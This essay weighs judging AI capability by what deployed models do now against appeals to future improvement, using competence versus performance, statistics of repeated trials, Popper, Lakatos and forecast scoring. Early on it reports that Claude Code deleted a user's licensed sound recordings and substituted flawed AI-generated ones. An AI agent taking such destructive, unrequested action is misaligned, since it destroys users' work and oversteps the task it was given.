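# Should AI capability be judged by what deployed models do now on real tasks?

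## The question and the two positions

The present-performance standard is the view that people should judge AI capability by what released models now do on real tasks, and give little or no weight to what later models may do. Its defenders usually object to the appeal to future improvement, which is the practice of answering reports of present failure by saying that later models will succeed. The dispute is mostly about large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text and underlie chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, companies have also turned LLMs into agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision.

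Kelsey Piper, a journalist who is often optimistic about AI, was working on an app that used recordings of the sounds of English. She had emailed an English teacher for permission to use them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted all the recordings and replaced them with AI-generated sounds that were slightly wrong. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes her account in arguing against *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay by Matt Shumer (2026), who heads an AI company. Shumer told readers that if AI half manages a job today, they can be almost certain it will do the job nearly perfectly in six months. People who report failures like Piper's tend to be told something similar.

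### Terms

Piper was using a deployed model, meaning one that customers or the public can use, with the safeguards and software that come with it. Any subscriber can open Claude, but a model that Anthropic is still training is not deployed. The work on her app was a real task, meaning that someone wanted it done for its own sake. Finding the dangerous clauses in a client's contract is also a real task for a lawyer.

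A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way and used to compare models. One benchmark tests whether agents can operate a computer. According to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a 2026 excerpt from a book on the AI industry, the best agent scored 12% on it in April 2024, when humans scored 72%. The excerpt says Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

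The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For example, Claude Code is a harness that lets a Claude model open and edit files and, as Piper found, delete them. A harness can matter more than the model inside it. Duke, in *It's just a model*, thinks the biggest recent step in software engineering was Claude Code and not any particular model. A vendor can also sometimes fix a failure by changing the harness without changing the model.

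Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and retries. Shumer's advice to rephrase a request, add context and try again is the simplest kind. The term matters because capability, what a system can do under suitable conditions, differs from performance, what it does on a given occasion.

### The case for judging what exists

Watts Martin made this case in 2024, in Coyote Tracks' *Judge the AI that exists, not the AI you imagine*. Martin begins with a maxim of technology reviewers: buy a product for what it does now, because the update you are hoping for may never arrive, or may arrive without the feature you wanted. Plenty of people who apply the maxim to other hardware and software, Martin complains, throw it out when the product is generative AI. Martin does not number the steps, and the one about sellers comes mainly from other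 critics, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can observe what a released model does now.
2. Nobody can observe what a later model will do.
3. The people who promise improvement often gain when others believe them.
4. So people should judge AI by the models that exist.

Martin lists the failings of LLMs in 2024. They sometimes gave confident false answers (hallucinations), more often on obscure subjects. They were often worse than an intern at summarizing long, complex documents. When they misread a request, users struggled to work out how to correct them. Martin mostly asks questions about the future, which is consistent with the second premise. One is whether unpredictable output is intrinsic to LLMs. Another is whether fixing it will require new lines of research and take years instead of months.

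Observing the present is harder than the numbered version makes it look. Shumer is also describing the present when he says that he tells the AI what app he wants, leaves for four hours, and comes back to something that is usually perfect. Within weeks, Piper found the same sort of tool sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. Programmers' experiences differ in the same way. In *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, Glyph (2026) reports a terrible experience with generative AI as a productivity tool. Armin Ronacher, replying to an earlier post by Glyph, attributed the difference in their results to having learned over time how to use the tools. They may all be right about what they saw. Marcus complains that Shumer gives no data on how often the systems make errors, and without such data, people who try to judge AI by what it does now have only their own experience to go on.

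The premise that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate is well supported. Isaac Saul, in *Let's see if AI can do my job*, found Shumer's essay interesting but pointed out that Shumer has invested heavily in the sector he praises. *Russell's Teapot*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that the whole AI investment boom rests on the promise of imminent "superintelligence". This incentive is a reason to discount sellers' predictions, and equally their claims about current products, but it isn't evidence that AI won't improve.

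People can reasonably plan for things they can't yet observe, as they do when they buy heating oil for next winter. The reviewers' maxim is sensible because it governs decisions in which the buyer pays now, uses the product now, and can usually buy the improved version if it ever appears. Martin stays fairly close to that case. The essay ends with his advice not to tell everyone that the computer from *Star Trek* is around the corner, and not to make purchases or business decisions as if it were. Martin also grants that LLMs are already useful for some things.

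Other writers take this standard further. Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, hoped that in 2026 people would stop caring about what others believe AI might do and respond to its "real, present capabilities". His example was ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product, which spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, wants to see AI change the world around him as much as cars and electric light did. This test is much stricter, and it partly measures adoption, since a capable system can go unused. DeBoer also allows the car a quarter of a century to remake the American landscape, while ChatGPT has had about four years.

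### The reply from the pace of change

In early 2024 the blogger Atrios looked at the output of OpenAI's new video generator and was unimpressed. Editing out a sixth finger was probably more work than it was worth, he suspected, and some things have to be better than pretty good before they are any use. Kevin Drum answered him in Jabberwocking's *AI video isn’t perfect yet. So what?* (2024). Drum's post is short and exasperated. Filled out with a premise about decisions that he leaves unstated, the reasoning is:

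1. The technology is changing fast.
2. So a description of today's models is soon out of date.
3. Anyone making a decision that plays out over later years needs an estimate of the systems of those years.
4. So present performance is not enough to judge by.

Drum bases his argument almost entirely on the speed of progress. When he wrote, ChatGPT, which he considered the first really good public LLM, was fifteen months old, and the Google paper that introduced its underlying design was less than seven years old. He expected LLMs to reach a limit eventually, as earlier kinds of neural network had, but thought that by then far greater computing power would make a better successor possible.

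The easiest claim to confirm is that snapshots of AI capability go out of date. When Martin wrote, GPT-4 was the model to criticize and GPT-5 was hypothetical; GPT-5 has since been released and superseded. In February 2026, Shumer named GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the best models to use and warned that the best choice changed every couple of months. Later that year, Duke compared newer models, Astra and Fable. A list of failings from 2024 may still apply to these models, but someone has to rerun the tests to find out.

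Shumer's essay is full of decisions about later years, such as what to tell children about college and how much debt to take on. A student starting a degree now will graduate into a job market with different models. Obsolete therefore considers both what AI can actually do and how quickly that is changing.

But fast average improvement doesn't answer Atrios's point. Usefulness often depends on crossing a threshold, and a system can improve quickly for years without crossing it. Obsolete, which takes rapid progress very seriously, concedes that the practical difference between automating 99.9% of a process and automating all of it can be vast. Drum himself partly admitted this about driverless cars, which had seemed "almost there" for most of a decade.

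Two of Drum's readers challenged that point. One said that every complex technology moves quickly while the easy problems are being solved and slows down when only the hard ones remain. Another compared steady improvement to getting better at climbing trees, which brings nobody closer to the moon, and added that no one knew whether LLMs were in that position. A third reader supported Drum, giving a reason why cars might be a bad comparison: LLMs began with existing human writing, whereas developers of driverless cars had to collect their data on real roads in real time, with lives at risk.

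Fast change also makes the required estimate harder to produce. Drum thought LLMs could improve at half their recent rate and still "take over the world by the end of the decade", and a reader reasonably complained that nobody knew what taking over the world meant. Shumer gave a period of six months, which ended in August 2026, but he never said what counts as half working or nearly perfect, so it would be hard to show that he was wrong.

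### Four questions about capability

It is possible to accept every premise of both arguments. Later models are unobservable, sellers do have an interest, the technology does change quickly, and some decisions do depend on the systems of 2030. Much of the quarrel comes from using the one word "capability" for several different questions:

- What will this product do for me today?
- What can the model do at its best?
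- What can the most advanced models anywhere do?
- What will models be able to do in some years?

Martin's maxim fits the customer's question about a product. The useful evidence is repeated trials on the customer's own work, with the settings the customer will use and the time spent checking counted. Piper's lost recordings count in full, even if a more careful user might have avoided the loss. In *How to argue with an AI booster*, published in Where's Your Ed At, Ed Zitron insists that customers have no duty to discover what a product is good for, which seems right for buying decisions. But "the AI that exists" is several products. Shumer claims that the free versions are more than a year behind the paid ones and that the apps often default to a faster, weaker model, so two people who both say they tried ChatGPT last week may have used quite different products.

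Evidence of what a model can do at its best has to come from people who have worked at eliciting it. The enthusiast's advice to "just use a better prompt" is relevant here, but Glyph's rules of engagement forbid it, along with "just" using a newer version or an agent. Glyph's reason is that a picture of a jackpot doesn't refute the claim that slot machines lose players money on average. The picture does show that the machine can pay out, though. So the enthusiast may be right about what the model can do while Glyph is right about what using it is worth, and each will think the other has missed the point. Some failures also don't call for more elicitation. In *Are better models better?*, Benedict Evans says the useful criticism of a test that went badly for him was that he had given a system with variable output a task that needed the same right answer every time, not that he had chosen the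 wrong prompt or model.

The most advanced models may not be on sale. Obsolete reports that OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it in March 2023, so the public saw a leap less than four months after ChatGPT's debut and got a false impression of the pace of progress. During those seven months, anyone who judged AI by released models underestimated what it could already do. Zitron advises readers who hear about the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the Math Olympiad to ask why the company hasn't released it. That's a good question for a customer, but it doesn't address what AI can already do. Still, outsiders can't try an unreleased model, and unless independent testers get access, they have only the developer's account. The premise about sellers is strongest in this case.

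Of the four, only what models will do in some years needs a forecast. A single failure or success today is little evidence of it. The relevant evidence is a series of measurements over time, reasons to think the trend will continue or stop, and the record of people who have made such forecasts before. Zitron suggests that anyone who hears "AI will" should get the speaker to agree to a date and then hold them to it. Sceptics should be held to their predictions in the same way. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, Kelsey Piper (2025) reviewed people's predictions for 2025 and was struck by how badly the ones that followed from liking or disliking AI had done.

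## What a capability is, and what success and failure show

Claude Code did Piper's job badly when it deleted her recordings, but that doesn't settle whether it could have done the job well. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction between ability and behaviour in 1965. He called a speaker's knowledge of a language competence, and the speaker's use of it on a given occasion performance. Counting mistakes doesn't show whether someone lacks competence or only performed badly. A native English speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", while someone who speaks only English and can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

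*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to LLMs. We can observe only performance, so any claim about competence is an inference, and the dispute is about which inferences are justified.

### Fair tests

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people who compare humans with machines should learn from those who study infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists found that infants do know something about gravity by showing them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, apparently surprised.

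A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers had people raise a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky and teach him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone takes three rules for comparing people with machines from research on image-recognition programs:

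- Limit machines as people are limited. Tiny changes to a picture, too small for people to see, can make a program mislabel it. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of such programs. To make them call a cat a dog, the researchers then had to change the picture so much that people who saw it briefly also called it a dog.
- Limit people as machines are limited. Programs confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone made people pick from the same labels, and people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
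- Give each the version of the task that suits it. People recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose them by testing the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed too.

Firestone could not attribute one failure to an unfair test. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on puzzles about abstract shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little or no better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone took this failure to reflect a deep difference between the networks and people.

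Firestone wants to know whether machines see the way people do. A hospital buying image-recognition software has a different question, and it gains little from learning that a doctor limited to the same short list of labels might have made the same mistake. It is still useful, though, to look for obstacles in the test before blaming the model. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra demands in a task can hide what a model can do. The human side of the comparison needs checking too. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner complains that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

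### What it means for a model to "try"

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) build on these ideas to define capability. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some background conditions, such as a prompt and settings, under which the model's outputs reliably succeed across many instances of X when they are best explained as directed at doing X.

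They include trying in their definition of a capability because a model can be right by accident. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The chatbot gives the right answer, but the user has learned nothing about whether it can add. If a capability were just reliable success under some conditions, a prompt that gave away the answer would be enough to give the model that capability.

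Harding and Sharadin propose a test of behaviour that doesn't require the model to want anything. The output should change when something that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. A chatbot that is really adding will give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. The chatbot told to say 57 fails because it still says 57 when the numbers change.

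This works well for sums. Harding and Sharadin admit that it works less well for translation, where almost any change to the wording matters, and that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model. The definition may also excuse too much. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like the small kiwis.

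A model might get the plain version right but, when the small kiwis are mentioned, subtract them and answer 185. An irrelevant change has altered its answer, so by the behavioural test it wasn't trying to solve the problem in either case. Harding and Sharadin tell evaluators to discard outputs that aren't attempts, but doing so here would discard the failure that shows how fragile the skill is. Their procedure partly guards against this. It requires evaluators to fix the test for trying in advance, and advises them to be wary of crediting a model with an ability if it tries on only a narrow range of questions. In hard cases, this seems to me the most important part of their procedure.

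The definition also doesn't say how reliable a model must be. Harding and Sharadin name no success rate, and they point out that even one instance of something like hate speech may be cause for concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) uses two cut-offs. If a model's chance of solving a task is practically zero, the task is beyond it. If the chance is above some minimum, the model has the capability, and lucky guesses don't count. The minimum can be anything above 0, up to 1, so someone still has to choose it. The sensible choice depends on how much harm a failure does and how hard it is to notice. A model that succeeds one time in fifty can be useful to a mathematician with software that checks proofs, but not to a pharmacist checking doses.

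A model's results also depend on the conditions of the test. Asking a model to reason step by step can raise its scores without altering the model, so it would be odd to say that the prompt created the ability. But enough added help makes it a different system. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model, and would say the same of one with sufficiently complex software around it. For agents, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define the system as the LLM plus its harness. On that view, "Can Claude do this?" and "Can Claude Code do this?" are separate questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, therefore want evaluators to identify the exact system and record its settings, tools and computing budget.

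Harding and Sharadin would compare two models fairly by looking for the conditions that suit each one best, even if that means using different prompts. This is the right way to compare what models can do, but a poor way to choose a product, since most customers will never find those conditions.

### Capabilities that nobody can use

A sceptic could fairly object that there is always another prompt to try, so failure could never rule out a hidden ability. On this view, if thousands of users can't get a model to do a job, we shouldn't credit it with the capability, because a capability has to be something people can draw out in use.

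The objection has force because the definition contains the word "some", and no list of failed prompts can prove that no prompt works. It therefore seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the person who claims the capability, since they only have to produce one set of conditions in which the model succeeds reliably.

But "nobody can draw it out" may be true of the product and not of the model. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output a model produces. The product can't produce such output, but the model still can, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still breakable. A customer can ignore that ability, but a company deciding how carefully to guard the model has to consider it, because someone might gain access to the model without the filter.

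A harder case for the definition is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin concede that most of us would say it had lost the ability. They suggest the definition could count only actions that are practically available to the model, meaning ones it has some real likelihood of taking. That change would bring them close to agreeing with the sceptic that behaviour nobody could draw out under any conditions isn't a capability.

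Even if nobody has yet got a model to do a task, it may still be possible. New ways of prompting have repeatedly got better results out of existing models, so a week of failed casual attempts is weak evidence that a model can't do something. Months of failure by skilled people with good tools and a large budget are much stronger evidence.

### Reading too much into one performance

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) warned of the opposite mistake. He thought that people who heard of a machine performing a task routinely credited it with the general competence of a person who could do the same. People are good at judging one another's competence from small performances. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you clear directions, you can reasonably ask them how to pay for the bus. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, you assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee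 flies and that people don't eat Frisbees. The image-labelling software of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer questions about how far a Frisbee flies or whether people eat them.

His example no longer works, since any current chatbot can answer questions about Frisbees. But his warning doesn't depend on the example, and he repeated it after ChatGPT came out, according to the blog post *Performance and Competence*. Mitchell makes a similar point about LLMs with the phrase "jagged intelligence". In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and also failed at simple school problems.

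A high score sometimes measures something other than the skill people have in mind. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that its training data included the earlier problems. She also describes a network that was highly accurate at spotting malignant skin lesions, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

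Critics should also be careful about generalizing from failures, because if uneven ability makes a model's success at one task weak evidence about neighbouring tasks, it makes a failure weak evidence too. Newport gives the example of ChatGPT Agent struggling with a drop-down menu. A person who can't work a menu probably can't do much else on a computer, but it isn't safe to infer the same about a machine.

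### Counting successes and failures

On any one task, though, a success is more informative than a failure. If a model completes a task once without help, then the task is possible for it. The help matters because a person who corrects the model halfway has done part of the work. Luck matters too. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It could write a correct proof by chance, but we wouldn't say it can do mathematics. Luck can plausibly explain a right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not a long program that works. When luck is implausible and the task is new, so that the model can't have memorized the solution, one success is very good evidence that the task is possible for it.

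A failure shows much less. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed test item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer might be to blame. Even when the failure is genuine, it only limits how high the success rate can be. Suppose a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of no success in $n$ tries is

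$$(1-p)^n.$$

To find the highest success rate $p$ that is still plausible after $n$ independent attempts have all failed, statisticians commonly set the probability of that outcome, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 0.05 and solve for $p$. The result is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ unless $n$ is small.

| Tries, all failures | Highest plausible success rate (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
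| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

So thirty failures in a row still allow a success rate of about 10%. A model that succeeded 5% of the time would produce such a run about one time in five. Most anecdotes report a single failure, which rules out almost none of the possible success rates.

These figures assume that the tries are independent and that the conditions are the ones you care about. Thirty failures with a bad prompt put an upper limit on the success rate for that prompt only. If the model failed every time because it couldn't open the file, the thirty tries give no more evidence than one.

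Repeated trials also distinguish what a model can do at least once from what it can do reliably. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance of succeeding every time is $p^k$. When $p$ is 60%, these chances are 93.6% and 21.6% for three tries, and 99.99% and 0.6% for ten. An enthusiast who says the model nearly always succeeds eventually and a critic who says it can't be trusted may therefore be describing the same model.

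The higher figure is useful only if someone can recognize the good attempt. A programmer with thorough tests can run a model three times and keep the version that passes, but a lawyer who wants a model to find the dangerous clauses in a contract can't choose among three different lists without reading the contract. Dependable use requires a model to succeed consistently, and to have a 90% chance of succeeding three times out of three, it needs to succeed about 96.5% of the time on each attempt.

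Two very different models can also have the same average success rate of 60%. One has a 60% chance of success on every task. The other always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Retrying doesn't help the second model, but a user who learns which tasks it can do can rely on it completely for those. Running each task once can't distinguish the two models, so evaluators have to repeat the same tasks.

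### Which of these the present-performance standard measures

The present-performance standard measures how dependable a model is in use, because people who rely on a released model get its bad runs as well as its good ones. Harding and Sharadin would call this a deployment-specific ability, and they agree that it is often what people care about most. Measuring it requires counting every attempt, and neither Shumer's perfect apps nor Newport's drop-down menu provides that count.

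Judging AI by what deployed models do now on real tasks can show that something is possible, but not that it is impossible. If a deployed model has done a task without help, and the task was new to it, then AI can do that task. Where deployed models fail, a better prompt, a different harness or an unreleased model might still succeed. A 5% success rate today also doesn't show whether a model will ever be dependable, since a low rate is no evidence that the rate will rise.

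## When a claim about future improvement can be tested

A model that succeeds one time in twenty today might succeed nineteen times in twenty next year, or it might not improve. If a forecast about this has a deadline, anyone can check it by waiting until then. Defenders of the present-performance standard often conclude that claims about next year's model can't be checked because nobody can observe it yet, but this is true of only some claims.

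### What a claim rules out

In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, the law of conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, so a single working one would refute it. In his view, someone who states a theory asserts only that the observations it rules out will not occur.

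A single success would confirm the claim that "AI will eventually do X", but failures can't refute it, because if no model can do X by 2050, a later one still might. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of "unicorns exist", which no failed search can refute because there might be a unicorn somewhere else. The claim "a released model will do X at 80% success by the end of 2027" can be refuted, because it is false if no released model has reached that rate by then.

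The sceptic's claim that "no LLM will ever do X" has the opposite problem, because one success would refute it but no number of failures could prove it. By Popper's criterion it is the better of the two undated claims, since the person making it risks being proved wrong, but it is still of little use to someone who has to make a decision this year.

An undated claim can become testable when someone adds a theory to it. Chemists searched for element 72 without success until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties, so they knew what to look for. Similarly, someone might claim that AI will eventually do X and add that its success rate, now 5%, will double every year. They would then be predicting 10% next year, 20% the year after and 40% the year after that, and each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

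### Rescuing a failed prediction

Even with a deadline, a failed prediction doesn't show what went wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, such as how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all beliefs. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, you believe there are brick houses on Elm Street, but what you see suggests otherwise. You could give up the belief, or decide that you are on a different street or even hallucinating.

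Anyone who tests an AI system also relies on other assumptions: that the prompt was clear, that they chose a suitable model, that the harness let it open the files, that the grader made no mistakes. When the system fails, its defenders can blame any of these. Three replies are especially common:

- You used the wrong prompt.
- You used the wrong model.
- Wait for the next one.

The blogger chluebi, in *A Modern Luddite Guidebook to AI Discourse*, compares the complaint about prompts to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalization by disqualifying every counterexample. If only good prompts count, and a prompt is good only if it works, no bad result can count against the model. chluebi also observes that anyone who believes models will improve forever can dismiss most criticism of their output. But after going back to some older models, chluebi wondered how they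 had ever been tolerable.

Popper knew that people can always rescue a theory by calling conflicting results unreliable, or by saying that the discrepancy will disappear as our understanding advances. He says defenders of Newton often used both arguments against Einstein. His rule was to accept an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test.

He had good reason not to ban such rescues altogether. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated its position and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein was the first to explain Mercury's orbit satisfactorily. Both rescues were reasonable, even though one was wrong, because both gave astronomers something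 to look for.

By this standard, "you used the wrong prompt" is a good reply if the person who makes it supplies a better prompt and says how often it will work, because the critic can then try it the same day. "You used the wrong model" is also a good reply if the person names a model that the critic can use. Someone who says "wait for the next one" needs to say which release they mean, by what date it will be available, and how much better it will be at which tasks. Any of these replies is less credible the second time someone gives it, after their own suggestion has failed.

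In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argued that Popper had underestimated how stubborn good scientists are. They rarely drop a theory just because some facts contradict it, and they would have lost some excellent theories if they had. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, couldn't properly explain the Moon's motion when he published it. Lakatos therefore looked at the whole history of a theory's repairs. He described a research programme as a hard core of central ideas, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that its supporters are willing to change. A programme is progressive if it leads to surprising predictions and some of them come true, as when Halley's comet returned when predicted. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain things afterwards. His example was Marxists, who had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialized society and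 had to explain why it happened in Russia.

The belief that bigger LLMs will keep becoming more capable could be the hard core of a research programme. Its supporters earn credit when they name a task that every current model fails at, predict that the next model will do it, and turn out to be right, but not when they explain after each failure why the test was unfair. Sceptics who hold that LLMs only imitate patterns in text also have a programme, and they should be able to say which tasks the next model will still fail at.

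Lakatos's approach sets no deadline for success. He thought new programmes might need decades before they succeeded, and that scientists could honestly stay with a degenerating one as long as they kept its record public. That may be good advice for a researcher choosing what to work on, but it won't help a company that has to decide within days whether to sign a contract.

### Unknown limits and first steps

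When people told Brooks that he didn't understand how powerful future AI would be, he replied that this wasn't an argument. He thinks that nobody can refute claims about a technology far enough beyond our own, because we don't know its limits. To illustrate this, he imagines handing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton sees it play films and church music and display his own *Principia*, but he can't explain how it works, so he can't tell what else it might do. Prisms work forever, so he may assume that the phone will too, without being recharged. He may also wonder whether it can turn lead into gold.

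This is a good answer to the claim that future AI will be able to do anything. It is less convincing against the claim that next year's model will review a 200-page contract as well as this year's reviews a 20-page one, because we already know a fair amount about earlier models. Ignorance of a technology's limits is also a poor reason to say what it can't do. Newton, for example, would have been wrong to insist that the phone could never carry his voice to the other side of the world.

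The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, complained instead that people took early progress as a sign of eventual success. Following the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, he called this the first-step fallacy. Someone walking up a hill keeps getting higher, but that doesn't mean they will eventually reach the sky. A serious obstacle that nobody has noticed may lie ahead.

Dreyfus was right that early success doesn't guarantee later success, but it can still be evidence. It is evidence if it was more likely for an approach that will eventually succeed than for one that will stall. A walker gains height on the first morning whether or not the hill reaches the sky, so that gain isn't evidence of where the hill ends. But if a sceptic has said that the path stops at a certain ridge, and the walker gets past it, the sceptic's view becomes less likely.

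Some sceptics do specify a limit they expect machines to hit. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was an opponent of Dreyfus, so his summary may not be generous. Still, a claim like that is more useful than a general warning that progress may stall, because engineers can test it by building an arm.

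### How much a missed deadline counts

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how far a missed deadline should move someone. Suppose you are considering two hypotheses about when a released model will review contracts well enough for a law firm. On the fast hypothesis, there is an 80% chance that it will happen by the end of 2027. On the slow hypothesis, the chance is 20%. You think the two hypotheses are equally likely. If the deadline passes and no model can do it, then

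$$P(\text{fast}\mid\text{missed})=\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.8}=0.2.$$

The probability of the fast hypothesis has fallen from 50% to 20%, and that of the slow one has risen to 80%. If a model had met the deadline, the fast hypothesis would now be at 80% and the slow one at 20%. The miss doesn't refute the fast hypothesis, because a miss had a 20% chance of happening even if that hypothesis were true. But if a second, independent prediction with the same odds also failed, the probability of the fast hypothesis would fall to about 6%.

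If both sides drop the date and say only that models may succeed some day, a failure in 2027 is equally likely under both hypotheses, so both stay at 50%. The same thing happens if a believer names a date, the models miss it, and the believer then says they never really expected success so soon.

People who believe X will happen "eventually" can avoid this by saying roughly how likely they think it is to happen by different dates, without committing to a single deadline. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that X is impossible and a 50% chance that it will happen within ten years, with each year equally likely. After five years without X, they should lower the second probability from 50% to about 33%.

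The calculation can also include excuses about prompts. Suppose that testers in 2027 would miss a real ability one time in four. On the fast hypothesis, the chance of seeing no success is the 20% chance that no model has the ability, plus a quarter of the 80% chance that one does, which makes 40%. On the slow hypothesis, the same calculation gives 85%. If testers then find no model that can do the job, the probability of the fast hypothesis falls to 32% instead of 20%. The believer's point about the testing is fair, but it makes a difference of only 12 percentage points. To stay at 50%, the believer would have to say that the testers had no chance of noticing the ability.

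### Writing a forecast that someone can score

Popper wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Zitron's advice to get a date from anyone who says "AI will" is a start. A forecast that strangers could score needs a task, a threshold, a date, a judge and a probability. For the law firm, it might look like this:

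- Task: read 50 commercial leases that the model has never seen, and list every clause that could seriously harm the tenant.
- Threshold: a complete list, with nothing invented, for at least 40 of the 50 leases, with one try at each.
- Date: 31 December 2027, using a model that any member of the public can buy.
- Judge: two property lawyers, named in advance, who don't know whether a model or a colleague wrote the lists.
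- Probability: 70%.

The threshold is a count because people could dispute whether a result met a threshold of "80% reliable". A model whose true success rate was exactly 80% would get fewer than 40 out of 50 about 42% of the time, and its supporters could then say it had been unlucky. It also helps if the forecaster approves the prompt, harness and computing budget before the test, so that a failure is harder to blame on them afterwards.

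The lawyers may disagree about what counts as serious harm, and they may get some leases wrong. Popper saw a similar problem in science, where scientists have to decide whether to accept an observation before they can use it to refute anything. He compared them to a jury, which reaches a verdict by following agreed rules. The verdict can be mistaken, and a court can overturn it, but the trial can't end without a verdict.

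Adding a probability makes the forecast more honest but harder to refute. A forecaster who says 70% has allowed for both outcomes, so neither contradicts them. What people can do is score many such forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model passes the lease test, the 70% forecast scores

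$$(0.7-1)^2=0.09,$$

and if none does, it scores $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is worse than that would have done better to admit that they had no idea.

The Brier score also discourages bluffing. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse average of 0.30 by saying 100%. We can learn very little about a forecaster from one score, and anyone can get a good average by choosing easy questions, so the fairest comparison is between people who answered the same long list of questions.

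### Claims that nobody can test

A claim that nobody can test may still be true, and Popper didn't think such claims were meaningless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Copernicus, whose Sun-centred system at first made no predictions that could have shown it to be false. Later astronomers found ways to test it. Brooks says that of course it is possible in principle to build machines that think and act independently, and that he would never have gone into AI otherwise. No observation could refute that claim, and he may well be right. People who make an untestable claim can still offer reasons for others to judge, but they shouldn't expect the next model release to settle the matter.

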